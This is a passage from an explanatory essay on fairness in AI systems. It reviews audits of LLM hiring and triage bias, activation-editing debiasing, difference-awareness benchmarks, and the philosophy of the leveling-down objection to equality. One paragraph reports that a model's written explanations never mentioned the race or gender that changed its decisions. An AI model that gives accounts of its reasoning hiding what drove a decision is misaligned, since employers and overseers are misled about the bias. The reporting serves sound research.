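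This could explain why disabled candidates fared worst, but the comparison covers only three groups in one model family. The explanation also doesn't fit completely, because there were more examples about racial equality than gender equality, yet women got the larger advantage. Retraining the model with more examples about disability would test the explanation more directly.

### Why the audits disagree

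Some audits find much smaller effects, partly because their tests are designed differently. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models choosing between a man and a woman picked the woman 56.9% of the time. When the models rated the same résumés one at a time on a scale from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible, and no model favored them by a statistically significant amount.

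The two results are compatible. The résumés in each pair were closely matched, so a slight preference could decide the choice while barely changing a score. A slight preference can also decide a yes-or-no outcome for candidates near the cutoff, which may be why Gao and colleagues found gaps although their models never compared two candidates directly. An employer choosing among a few strong finalists would probably see a larger effect than one sorting a mixed pile of applications.

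In Rozado's study, adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen to 58.9%. When the names were replaced with neutral labels, each used for both men and women, the models chose men and women equally often. The order of the résumés mattered more than gender. The models picked the first résumé 63.5% of the time, so an audit that always listed women first would greatly exaggerate the favor toward them.

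Small effects are also easy to miss. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes an audit of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The adverse impact ratio, the kind of measure New York City requires, was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. When the researchers changed only names and pronouns, women and racial minorities got slightly higher ratings than White men, often by a few percentage points. The researchers suggest that post-training may have overcorrected for bias, but they didn't compare models before and after it.

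The small effects found in *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) are more informative than a single null result because the study tried to provoke bias. It tested three models with weaker candidates, a more casual prompt and language about fitting a company's culture, and checked that the models could tell good candidates from bad ones. Race and gender still had very little effect, although the one open-weight model responded to a few explicit signals of minority status.

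Bias may also vary with the type of job. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes JobFair, an earlier benchmark that covered healthcare, finance and construction. Seven of the ten models it tested were biased against men in at least one of those industries, but only some were biased in all three. The paper suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in job descriptions.

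### Realistic details that bring out the bias

A model that looks neutral in a simple test may still favor a group in actual use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models 111 real information technology résumés, changing only the name and pronouns. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

One of the four anti-bias instructions came from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023). The instruction warns against "positive discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups" as well as discrimination against them. So developers were already trying to prevent such favoritism in 2023, and instructions like this seemed to work in simple tests.

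Karvonen and Marks also found small racial gaps at first, averaging about 2 points or less in the four open-weight models they tested. Then they added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew to more than 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a significant bias appeared, it favored Black over White candidates and women over men.

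The bias was about as large after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's page, so those passages don't seem to explain it. A simpler explanation may be that the added details made the models more selective. When a model accepts nearly everybody, few candidates are close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the decision. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% with Meta's details.

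The models' written explanations didn't reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet made different decisions about 63 résumés depending on the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. It accepted a Black woman, giving her long technical experience as the reason, then rejected a White man with the same résumé, partly on the stated grounds that his experience was in government. An employer who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect bias.

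### Editing activations, and each group's own rate

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They fed each model short decision scenarios and averaged its activations separately for Black and White people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the activations that tracks race. They found a direction for gender the same way.

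While the model reads a résumé, the method moves its activations to a neutral midpoint along these directions. For one direction, the edit is

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v,u\rangle - b\big)\,u.$$

Here $v$ is the original activation, $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $\langle v,u\rangle$ is how far the activation lies along $u$. The value $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. After the edit, every activation has the value $b$ along $u$, whatever the candidate's race. The method applies the edit at every layer and to every piece of text.

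Judged by the gap, this worked well. The gap always fell below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black university's alumni network, even though the researchers had found the direction using other clues.

The main text reports the gaps, but an appendix gives each group's acceptance rate before and after the edit. The table below averages those rates over the four anti-bias instructions. In the General Motors tests, the prompt also included an instruction to select only the top 10% of candidates.

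| Company details | Model | White candidates accepted | Black candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% → 33.2% | 45.5% → 32.7% |
| Meta | Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% → 79.5% | 80.7% → 79.1% |
| Meta | Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% → 66.9% | 58.6% → 67.1% |
| Meta | Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% → 86.5% | 85.1% → 86.9% |
| General Motors | Mistral Small 24B | 62.6% → 63.1% | 68.4% → 63.3% |
| General Motors | Gemma-2 27B | 59.2% → 55.6% | 64.5% → 56.1% |
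| General Motors | Gemma-3 12B | 56.6% → 74.5% | 61.9% → 74.0% |
| General Motors | Gemma-3 27B | 75.3% → 82.1% | 77.8% → 82.1% |

The same edit had very different effects. With Meta's details, Mistral leveled down. Black candidates lost 12.8 points, and White candidates gained nothing, with a small drop of one or two decisions per prompt. Gemma-2 also leveled down in the General Motors test, where both groups lost. Both Gemma-3 models accepted more candidates of each race, but White candidates gained more. The remaining two cases are transfers only technically, because White candidates gained a point or less.

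The same decisions also show leveling down when sorted by gender. With Meta's details, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 43.1% to 34.1% for women and from 36.3% to 31.8% for men. Women were the favored sex, but Black men also lost the advantage they had because of their race.

The midpoint is between activations, so the two groups' acceptance rates won't necessarily meet halfway between their original values. The method doesn't try to minimize errors or keep the total number of interviews steady, so the level at which the rates meet is largely accidental.

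Karvonen and Marks say that the changes in overall acceptance in these realistic tests mostly come from correcting bias. This is plausible for Mistral but can't explain Gemma-3 12B, where both groups' acceptance rates ended well above either group's original rate. Correcting a bias between two groups shouldn't by itself raise both rates. Gemma-3 12B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell by 3.7 points, while the other three models lost about 1 point or less, so the edit probably affected more than race and gender in that model.

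The study also has no record of which candidates deserved an interview, so the extra acceptances could be good decisions or mistakes. Even before the edit, the models accepted far more than the instructed 10% of candidates in the General Motors tests. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would need to rank the candidates, and the edit could affect a ranking quite differently.

### A prompt that narrowed a triage gap

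In emergency medicine, the audits found that some models put women at a disadvantage. Young and Matthews tested a debiasing prompt that tells a model to judge urgency only by clinical signs and ignore demographics. The table compares the results with those for the ordinary prompt. As before, the gap is the difference between the shares of women and men placed in the two most urgent levels.

| Model | Gap, ordinary → debiasing prompt | Flip rate, ordinary → debiasing prompt |
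|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.1 → 0.6 points | 11.7% → 11.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.7 → 0.0 points | 43.8% → 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.4 → 1.9 points | 12.0% → 11.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.2 → 1.3 points | 12.7% → 34.3% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.4 → 2.8 points | 9.9% → 38.1% |

For Gemini, the debiasing prompt cut the gap by 73% without reducing agreement with the hospital's own ratings. But the flip rate stayed at 11.7%, and the flips only became more balanced. The female version got the less urgent rating 1.34 times as often as the male version under the ordinary prompt, and 1.10 times as often under the debiasing prompt.

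That is an improvement for women as a group, but not for the individual patients whose rating still depends on gender. Random variation explains little of Gemini's flip rate, since repeating identical cases hardly ever changed its rating. Removing the patient's name, age and gender from the prompt was much more effective, lowering the flip rate to 0.5%. It also slightly reduced agreement with the hospital's ratings, perhaps because age is medically relevant.

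It is unclear from the published gaps whether Gemini rated more women as urgent, fewer men as urgent, or both. But in a crowded emergency department, moving one patient back in the queue usually moves another forward.

The same prompt worsened the results for two other models. GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate nearly quadrupled, its gap grew, and its flips now more often gave the male version the less urgent rating. Some of the extra flips may be random. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried several debiasing prompts on other tasks and found none that reduced bias consistently across models and groups.

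Asking Gemini to reason step by step produced a more extreme example of misleading parity. The gender gap fell to 0.2 points, and the flips no longer favored either gender, but Gemini had nearly stopped sorting patients by urgency. It put 93% of them in the most urgent level, and its agreement with the hospital's ratings, beyond what chance would produce, fell almost to zero.

### Differences that a model should recognize

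Paired tests count any change in the answer as a mistake, which makes sense when only a name on a résumé changes. For other questions, the right answer depends on the group. U.S. law allows a synagogue to restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, but it bars most employers from choosing staff by religion.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Angelina Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to recognize such cases difference awareness. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups identically. They then built eight new benchmarks of 2,000 questions each, split evenly between questions where a difference between groups matters to the answer and questions where the correct answer treats the groups the same.

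Four of the benchmarks are about facts, such as US law, grounds for asylum, religious populations, and which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four involve value judgments, such as which stereotype is more harmful or who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

The researchers use two scores. Let $A$ be the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out a group, $N$ the number of questions where it should do so, and $F$ the number where it picks out a group although it should treat them the same. Then

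$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+F}.$$

A model that always answers that the groups are the same has a difference awareness of zero. One that always answers that they differ may score well on difference awareness, but its false alarms lower its contextual awareness. Suppose a model correctly picks out a group in 700 of 1,000 cases and wrongly does so in 100 others. Its difference awareness is 70% and its contextual awareness is 87.5%.

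Ordinary fairness scores are a poor measure of this ability. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two existing benchmarks, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Among the ten models tested, those with better general knowledge had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. The tests date from late 2024, and newer models may do better.

Angelina Wang and colleagues then added four debiasing prompts from earlier research to three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation now said neither sex was. The exception was asylum, where the prompts may have led models to recognize one persecuted group's claim instead of rejecting both groups' claims.

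The drops were larger on the benchmarks about values, but they are harder to interpret. One benchmark has questions about whether there should be a greater effort to increase a group's representation in an occupation, and it counts "no additional effort" as wrong when the group is underrepresented. People who oppose affirmative action would disagree, so a changed answer may reflect a different view of fairness rather than a loss of knowledge. The drops on factual questions are clearer evidence of harm, because the prompts turned some correct answers into incorrect ones.

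By contrast, prompts that encouraged models to notice differences improved difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models also distinguished between groups when the differences didn't matter. A general instruction can make a model more or less likely to distinguish between groups, but it doesn't specify when the model should do so.

This is a reason to test debiased hiring models on more than pairs of résumés. Karvonen and Marks aimed to stop race and gender from influencing a model's decisions while preserving its general knowledge of them. MMLU only roughly checks whether that knowledge remains. Asking the edited model when an employer must accommodate a hijab, or which jobs employ few women, would show more directly whether debiasing had removed knowledge the model needs along with its favoritism.

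## The leveling-down objection to equality

When Karvonen and Marks edited Mistral's activations, the gap between women and men narrowed because the model accepted fewer of both. Somebody who cares about equality might say that this was bad overall but good in one respect, because the two groups ended up closer together. Philosophers disagree about whether it was good even in that respect.

### The argument

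The best-known statement of the objection comes from Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, which is aimed at a view called telic egalitarianism. Telic egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself. It makes the world worse even when it causes no envy, conflict or loss of self-respect. The objection goes like this:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it by harming the better off and helping nobody makes things better in at least one respect.
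2. Removing inequality in that way makes things better in no respect.
3. So inequality is not bad in itself.

In one of Parfit's cases, some people can see and others are blind. Blinding the sighted would end this inequality without helping the blind. A telic egalitarian who objects to natural inequalities has to say that blinding them would be an improvement in one way.

Telic egalitarians don't have to say anyone should do this. Nearly all of them also care about how well off people are, so they can call the act monstrous. The objection is to the much weaker claim that something about the result is good.

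Still, blinding people is such a terrible act that it's hard to judge the result separately. Another of Parfit's cases avoids this problem because no one acts wrongly. A natural disaster destroys the extra resources of everyone who is better off, and nobody gains. The telic egalitarian must still consider the result better in one way. Parfit thinks the objection has great force but isn't decisive.

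### The person-affecting premise

A common reason for accepting premise 2 is that an outcome can't be better in any way unless it is better for somebody. If this is true, premise 2 follows, since leveling down is better for nobody. Parfit calls a principle of this kind the Person-affecting Claim. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, calls it the Slogan and argues that it is the source of much of the objection's appeal.

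Temkin thinks it is false that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Suppose a generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If they don't wait, they will be better off, but their children will have worse lives than the children they would have had later. Those later children would have been different people, so the children born now haven't missed out on a better life. Not waiting is therefore worse for nobody, yet most people still think it is the worse choice.

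Temkin's other main example compares two afterlives. In one, saints fare well and sinners fare badly. In the other, nobody is worse off than in the first, but the sinners fare better than the saints. Many people would say something is wrong with the second afterlife, even though it is worse for no one. If so, justice can matter in a way that doesn't reduce to what is good for particular people, and perhaps equality can too.

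Defenders of the premise can narrow it, for instance to cover only choices that don't affect who will exist and only losses that people don't deserve. It then no longer applies to either example. Temkin replies that anyone who makes these exceptions has to explain why equality isn't another one.

Ramsay argues that we can understand freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights in terms of how they affect people, but not equality of outcome. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) gives up the Person-affecting Claim and instead bases the objection on a distinction between ideals that tie value to individuals in a particular way and ideals that don't. On that approach, someone could reject the intrinsic value of equality without having to reject every other impersonal ideal.

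Parfit doesn't think the objection needs the Person-affecting Claim. Many people, including Parfit, deny that it would have been good for Hitler to suffer, unknown to anyone, for what he did. Parfit denies it because he thinks nobody has the kind of free will that deserving to suffer would require, not because the suffering would have benefited no one. If "it's good for no one" isn't enough to refute retribution, it probably isn't enough to refute egalitarianism either.

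Without the claim, premise 2 rests on people's direct reactions to the cases. Temkin doesn't share those reactions. He says a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some are, because it is unfair for some to be blind through no fault of their own. Neither side has much further argument to offer. The reaction against leveling down is very widespread, which is some evidence for premise 2 but not an independent argument for it.

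### Better in one respect, worse overall

The most common reply is that equality is only one value among several. A pluralist egalitarian can accept premise 1, deny premise 2, and still hold that leveling down is worse overall. On this view, people find premise 2 plausible because they confuse it with the true claim that leveling down is worse overall.

Parfit distinguishes two kinds of pluralist. Strong egalitarians think greater equality can sometimes make an outcome better overall even though some people lose and nobody gains. Moderate egalitarians think the loss of well-being always outweighs the gain in equality in such cases. Moderates can still give equality real weight in other cases. For example, they can prefer a world with everyone at 100 to one with half at 70 and half at 200, although the second has a much higher average.

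Parfit (2012) responds that this does not free moderates from the objection. We should judge a moral theory by what it counts as making an outcome better or worse, not only by its final verdicts. A theory that counted people's shoe sizes as a tiny moral plus would be bad even if the plus never changed a decision. The two sides disagree about whether equality is as morally irrelevant as shoe size.

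Moderates also face a problem if they measure inequality by adding up how far each person falls below each person who is better off. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that they can then avoid the objection only by giving inequality very little weight. Suppose 1,000 people are at well-being level 100 and one person is at 110. Bringing that person down to 100 removes 10 units of well-being, but it also removes 1,000 shortfalls of 10 units each, or 10,000 in all. If a unit of shortfall counts for more than a thousandth of a unit of well-being, leveling down is an improvement overall.

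With a million people at 100, the limit would be a millionth, so a moderate who uses this measure has to give each shortfall almost no weight in a large society. The moderate could avoid this by using a different measure, such as one that averages the shortfalls. But the example shows that "it's only one value among others" is an incomplete answer unless the moderate also says how much weight that value gets.

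### Equality at a higher level, and equality with conditions

Other egalitarians deny premise 1. Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen argue that leveling down doesn't follow from the principle of equality, properly understood. Their principle favors outcomes in which everyone is better off, as well as equality, so it ranks equality at a high level above equality at a low one. They reject a purely structural principle, which is based only on the pattern of who has more and who has less.

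In the lending example, this principle ranks acceptance rates of 40/40 above 30/30, and 30/30 above 25/25. But the objection compares 30/30 with the original 40/30, where only one group is better off, and the principle alone doesn't rank those two. One natural addition is to measure every outcome against the best equal one, here 40/40. The original leaves only B short of that standard, whereas 30/30 leaves both groups short. By this measure, leveling down moves further from the ideal, so premise 1 is false.

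This works, but the principle may no longer be about equality. A critic could say that it has built concern for well-being into the definition, and so has combined the pluralist's two values under one name. The reply would be that equality matters only because well-being does, since there would be no point in distributing something equally if it were not good to have.

Conditional egalitarians deny premise 1 more directly. On one version of their view, greater equality makes an outcome better only if it benefits somebody. Temkin mentions a more general version, on which equality has value in some settings and none in others, but prefers to confront the objection directly.

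Nils Holtug has argued that conditional egalitarianism doesn't offer a plausible escape. One difficulty shows up if we compare three outcomes from the standpoint of equality alone:

- 31/31 is better than the original 40/30, because it is more equal and B benefits.
- 30/30 is exactly as equal as 31/31, so neither is better than the other in this respect.
- 30/30 is not better than 40/30, because nobody benefits.

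If 31/31 is better than the original with respect to equality, and 30/30 is as good as 31/31, then 30/30 should also be better than the original. On the conditional view, it isn't. Defenders of the view could say that 30/30 is worse than 31/31 with respect to equality, but then they need a principle like Christiano and Braynen's to explain why. Or they could give up the idea that "better with respect to equality" puts outcomes in a consistent order, which seems a serious drawback.

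### Inequality and relations between people

O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, agrees that inequality isn't bad in itself, but not because of the leveling-down objection. O'Neill finds it mysterious why a merely arithmetical pattern should matter, and argues that inequality is bad because of how it affects relations between people. It marks some as inferior, lets some dominate others, damages self-respect, encourages servility and undermines fellow feeling.

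This view mostly rejects premise 2. If a rich, class-ridden society with half its members at 100 and half at 150 becomes a classless one with everyone at 99, everyone is worse off, but no one has to treat anyone as a superior. O'Neill thinks this change is better in one way and might be better overall, because relations between equals have a value beyond their effect on anyone's well-being.

O'Neill concedes one case to the objection. In a class-bound society, half the people are at 150 and half at 100. Everyone then falls to 75, and the two halves start taking turns oppressing each other. The distribution is now equal, but social relations are even worse, and O'Neill accepts that nothing has improved. O'Neill thinks such cases are rare because large inequalities usually go together with domination and stigma.

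That may be right about whole societies, but it's less clear for a single algorithm. Suppose a cancer model has lower recall for one group and neither the patients nor their doctors know it. Patients can die because of the gap, but it is unlikely to make anybody servile, so lowering the other group's recall would do nothing for relations between the groups. A hiring model that employers openly use to rank one race below another is different because people can see the ranking and draw conclusions from it.

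Wolff (2000) defends a similar exception in *Levelling Down*. Leveling down can be right in special cases where the inequality has a symbolic meaning, even if it doesn't improve the situation of the worst off. For example, if a town reserved its better cemetery for one race and couldn't open it to everyone, it might be right to close it to new burials. The exception depends on what the unequal treatment expresses, which evaluators can't learn from a gap in rates.

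### The priority view and the sufficiency view

People who accept the objection can still care about the worst off. Parfit's alternative to egalitarianism is prioritarianism, or the priority view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off without comparing people with each other. Parfit's analogy is that people at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a benefit to a poor person matters more because of how little that person has, not because others have more.

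The priority view often supports taking from the better off to give to the worse off. But *Prioritarianism* (2014) explains that, on this view, the only way to improve a situation is to improve somebody's condition. Leveling down never does that, so the view seems immune to the objection.

Temkin, drawing on an argument by Ingmar Persson, thinks this advantage of the priority view is smaller than it looks. Suppose we can give the same benefit to a poor person or to a rich one. Most prioritarians say the outcome is better if the poor person gets it. But the benefit is the same size either way, so the extra goodness isn't extra goodness for anyone. If impersonal value is the problem with equality, the priority view has some of the same problem, though it never implies that a change is good when it helps nobody.

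According to the sufficiency view, it matters whether people have enough, but differences above that level don't matter. There is therefore nothing good about leveling down on this view either. In its simplest form, though, the view also implies that leveling down isn't bad if everyone still has enough afterwards. For example, it wouldn't matter if a millionaire lost half a fortune and remained comfortable.

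The table compares the four changes to the lending example with the original rates of 40/30. It assumes that every loan benefits the borrower by the same amount. Sufficiency is a view about people, but the closest equivalent for a metric is a floor on each group's acceptance rate.

| View | Leveling up (40/40) | Transfer (35/35) | Leveling down (30/30) | Leveling down that hurts both (25/25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
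| Equality is all that matters | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| Moderate pluralist egalitarianism | Better | Better | Worse overall | Worse overall |
| Priority view | Better | Depends on whose applicants are worse off | Worse | Worse |
| Sufficiency, with a floor of 35% | Better | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Sufficiency, with a floor of 30% | No difference | No difference | No difference | Worse |

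If applicants from A and B are otherwise equally well off, transferring loans from A to B leaves the same number of people at each level of well-being, so the priority view gives no reason to prefer either outcome. It supports the transfer only if the people in B who gain loans are worse off than the people in A who lose them, and a gap in acceptance rates doesn't establish that.

Some hiring models favor women and Black candidates. A prioritarian deciding whether to remove that advantage would consider how well off the candidates are in their lives as a whole, because the size and direction of the gap between groups wouldn't be enough to decide.

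The last row shows how much the sufficiency view depends on where the floor is set. If the floor is 30%, the view counts the outcome as no worse when 100 people in A lose their loans. The same would be true of a minimum rate constraint if it were not combined with the objective of minimizing errors.

A parity requirement can still level down when it is combined with a sufficiency threshold, because it still requires equality, now in the share of each group that has enough. Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another have enough, and a developer has to make these shares equal. The developer could bring both to 60% by pushing a quarter of those who have enough in the first group below the threshold.

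### Strict egalitarianism by default

Mittelstadt and colleagues accuse fair machine learning of "strict egalitarianism by default". They mean that researchers adopted equality as the goal without arguing for it, and then built methods that enforce it even when doing so makes people worse off.

This seems right as a description of gap metrics, which rank outcomes as someone who cared only about equality would. But few developers use such a metric alone. They also want accuracy, which makes their goals pluralist in a sense, so whether the charge applies to them depends on how they combine accuracy with equality.

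A hard parity constraint comes close to strict egalitarianism because it rules out every unequal outcome, so accuracy matters only in choosing among the equal ones. If the only options were 40/30 and 30/30, the constraint would require 30/30. In Parfit's terms, a developer who thought 30/30 was better overall would be a strong egalitarian.

A penalty on the gap is more flexible. Suppose a developer scores each outcome by its average acceptance rate minus a weight $\lambda$ times the gap:

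$$V = \text{average rate} - \lambda \times \text{gap}.$$

With groups of equal size, the original outcome scores $35 - 10\lambda$ and the leveled-down outcome, 30/30, scores 30. Leveling down therefore scores higher when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. A developer with a lower $\lambda$ is a moderate egalitarian, who cares about the gap but never enough to close it only by rejecting people from A. The transfer scores higher than the original at any positive $\lambda$.

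The cutoff depends on the size of the favored group. If A makes up only 10% of applicants, taking 10 points from its rate lowers the average by one point but closes the whole gap, so leveling down improves the overall score at any weight above 0.1. When few people are ahead, bringing them down lowers the total only slightly, which is a mild form of the problem with Gustafsson's measure. A developer could therefore be a moderate egalitarian on one dataset and a strong one on another with the same code.

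So "strict egalitarianism" accurately describes hard constraints and evaluations that report only the gap, but it describes penalties only when the weight is high. The words "by default" are probably the more important part of the charge, because a developer who picks a weight to get a good fairness score is unlikely to have asked which kind of egalitarianism that weight implies.

### Parity as a rule about treatment

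Parity metrics can also be interpreted without ranking outcomes as better or worse. Parfit distinguishes telic egalitarians, who think equality makes outcomes better, from deontic egalitarians, who think we should treat people equally for some other moral reason, such as fairness. Suppose half the world has a welfare level of 100 and the other half 200, and neither half has heard of the other. A telic egalitarian can say that it would be better for everyone to be at 140. A deontic egalitarian has no objection to the inequality, because nobody has treated anybody unfairly.

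Sune Holm reads parity criteria in this deontic way. When a bank's model makes more mistakes about one group than about another, the complaint is about how the bank treats people. Supporters of parity don't have to claim that equalizing the rates at 25% makes anything better, so an objection about better and worse outcomes doesn't apply to their view.

O'Neill doubts that deontic views avoid the objection so easily. Restated in terms of reasons, the objection is that it seems absurd that anyone could have a reason to bring about equality when doing so makes everybody worse off. A general duty to treat people as equals may avoid this version, but a specific duty to make their shares equal doesn't. A parity constraint looks like a specific duty, since it requires equal rates and places no other requirement on how anyone is treated.

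Parfit suggests a version of egalitarianism that would also avoid the restated objection. Perhaps people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down to theirs. O'Neill calls this kind of egalitarianism, which only levels up, peculiar and rather attenuated, but it seems sensible for a lender. It would support 40/40 and object to 30/30, and it might support the transfer if B's members could rise in no other way. It can't support using a gap metric alone.

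The deontic reading may also permit more inequality than its supporters want. Parfit points out that people who want equal shares only as protection against favoritism have no reason to correct an unequal result if they clearly tried to distribute something equally and the procedure innocently failed. A lender who took every care to avoid bias and still ended up with a 10-point gap would be in that position. Someone concerned only with favoritism should be more interested in paired tests, which check for it directly, than in group rates.

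People can demand more from an algorithm than equal treatment. *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how a system treats one person relative to another, from non-comparative ones. A reliable borrower from A who loses a loan at 30/30 can say, "I would have repaid." This complaint is non-comparative because it doesn't depend on how B is treated, so pointing out that B's reliable borrowers are doing just as badly doesn't answer it.

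### When the thing equalized is an error rate

Parfit's argument is about how well off people are. Most parity metrics equalize something else, and the objection doesn't carry over unchanged.

For one thing, a group's error rate isn't each member's chance of an error. In the lending example, A's true positive rate of 70% doesn't mean that each reliable borrower in A had a 70% chance of a loan. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, 350 of them were certain to get a loan and 150 were certain not to. Moving both groups to 60% gives 300 certain acceptances and 200 certain rejections in each, which equalizes the groups' rates without reducing the inequality between individuals.

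Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, make this kind of point against another of Holm's arguments, which defends parity in error rates and similar measures by applying the philosopher John Broome's principle that fairness can require giving people equal chances of a good. Castro and Loi reply that the principle is about the chances of actual individuals, which parity between groups doesn't equalize. This weakens the egalitarian case for parity even without the leveling-down objection, because if inequality between people is what's bad, a metric that leaves it in place needs some other justification.

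More errors also don't always mean less welfare. A dangerous defendant whom a court releases by mistake usually benefits from the error. If a county raised the rate of such errors for white defendants to match the rate for Black defendants, measured accuracy would fall for the white group. But more white defendants would go free, and the harm would fall on their victims. Whether this counts as leveling down depends on whose welfare we count.

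In other cases the loss is real, but the error rate doesn't show how large it is. Losing ten points of recall in a cancer model might mean missed tumors, while losing ten points in a model that recommends job training might mean a few wasted afternoons. Parfit's comparisons assume that each unit benefits every recipient equally. A point of recall may not, so applying any of the views in the table to recall first requires an estimate of how the errors affect people.

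A gap in error rates often matters because of what caused it. Lower recall for Black patients may mean that the developers trained the model on too few scans of Black patients, or that hospitals recorded their illnesses badly. Even someone who rejects telic egalitarianism therefore has a good reason to look at the gap. But this is a reason to collect better data, because making the model worse for white patients would close the gap without fixing the data.

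## When a lost advantage counts as a loss

The leveling-down objection concerns changes that help nobody. Debiasing often helps somebody, and people then argue about whether the group that lost an advantage had any claim to it. Their answers depend on the baseline, the state of affairs against which they measure the loss.

### One case, four baselines

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and each woman's application is identical to one of the men's except for the name. A hiring model selects 30 of the women and 20 of the men for an interview. (Audits have found smaller gaps.) The employer then debiases the model so that it treats the two applications in each pair alike. If the employer still holds 50 interviews, 25 women and 25 men get one. If it doesn't fill the slots that women lose, 20 women and 20 men get one.

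We could compare either result with any of four baselines:

- The earlier system: what each group got before the change.
- Equal treatment of identical cases: what each group would get if the name made no difference.
- An accurate system: what each group would get if the employer interviewed exactly the people who would do the job well. Assume that 25 of the women and 25 of the men would.
- No past injustice: what each group would get if earlier discrimination had never happened. Assume that these women matched the men's records despite having less access to training and promotion. Without those obstacles their records would be stronger, and perhaps 32 of them would get an interview.

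| Baseline | Women interviewed under it | Women's loss at 25/25 | Women's loss at 20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Equal treatment | As many as men | None | None |
| Accurate system | 25 | None | 5 |
| No past injustice | 32 | 7 | 12 |

At 25/25, women have lost something under two of the four baselines, although the facts are the same in every row. Equal treatment, like a parity metric, is met equally by 20/20, 25/25 and 30/30, but it does show that the men had a complaint before the change.

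The figure of 32 is invented, and no employer could calculate the real one, because a world without past discrimination would have had different applicants and probably different jobs. Using the same baseline outside hiring can also do serious harm. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) describes a hypothetical group with a higher risk of disease because its members have historically lived in areas without affordable, nutritious food. Fewer of them would be ill without that injustice, but lowering their diagnosis rate to match the other group's would deprive people who are ill now of treatment.

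### Harming and helping less

The no-harm condition uses the earlier system as its baseline, and *Yielding Fairness* similarly requires that no group's level of complaints rise above where it started. This fits the simplest account of harm, in which an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than before.

In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman rejects the before-and-after account of harm with the case of a patient whose disease is getting worse. A treatment slows the decline, so it plainly helps, yet the patient is worse off after it than before. The before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of the disease. The same comparison would be just as misleading if the employer debiased its model in the same month that a recession halved its hiring. Running both versions of the model on the same applicants would avoid the problem.

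A more popular account compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. By this standard the women are worse off, since 30 of them would have had interviews if the employer had left the model alone. Immerman objects that the alternative may not be a neutral point of comparison. In one example, a man chokes someone instead of doing something far worse, because anger management has taught him to hold back. The victim is better off than in the alternative but has still been harmed. A person can also be worse off than in the alternative without being harmed, as when someone helps them a little instead of a lot.

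So if the model's preference for women was a favor, the employer that removes it is only helping them less. But we can't assume it was a favor just because it came from the original model. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues that algorithms aren't value-neutral, with or without a fairness intervention.

Immerman's own proposal is that you harm people if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. Rejecting an applicant usually leaves that person where they already were. On this account, the employer probably didn't harm the women by debiasing the model, but it didn't harm the men by passing them over earlier either. If the men had a complaint, it must have been about something else. (The debate isn't over. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends the before-and-after comparison against its supposed counterexamples.)

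Discrimination is the obvious candidate. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Private Discrimination*, defines it as treating people worse than others because they belong to a different socially salient group, meaning one that matters in a wide range of social settings. The comparison is with other people rather than with one's own past, so an aid agency that reserves most of its money for white Protestant men discriminates against everyone else, even if they get a little money and are better off than before. Similarly, the original hiring model put men at a disadvantage relative to otherwise identical women, although it may have left no man worse off than before he applied. Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think all discrimination in this sense is wrong, so we can't conclude from the definition alone whether the employer had to stop.

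### Where the advantage came from

Weerts and colleagues distinguish several points at which inequality can enter a decision. Unequal circumstances can keep some people from developing their potential ("life's bias"). Measurements of the abilities people do develop can contain errors ("measurement bias"), and a model that makes predictions from those measurements can add distortions of its own ("technical bias").

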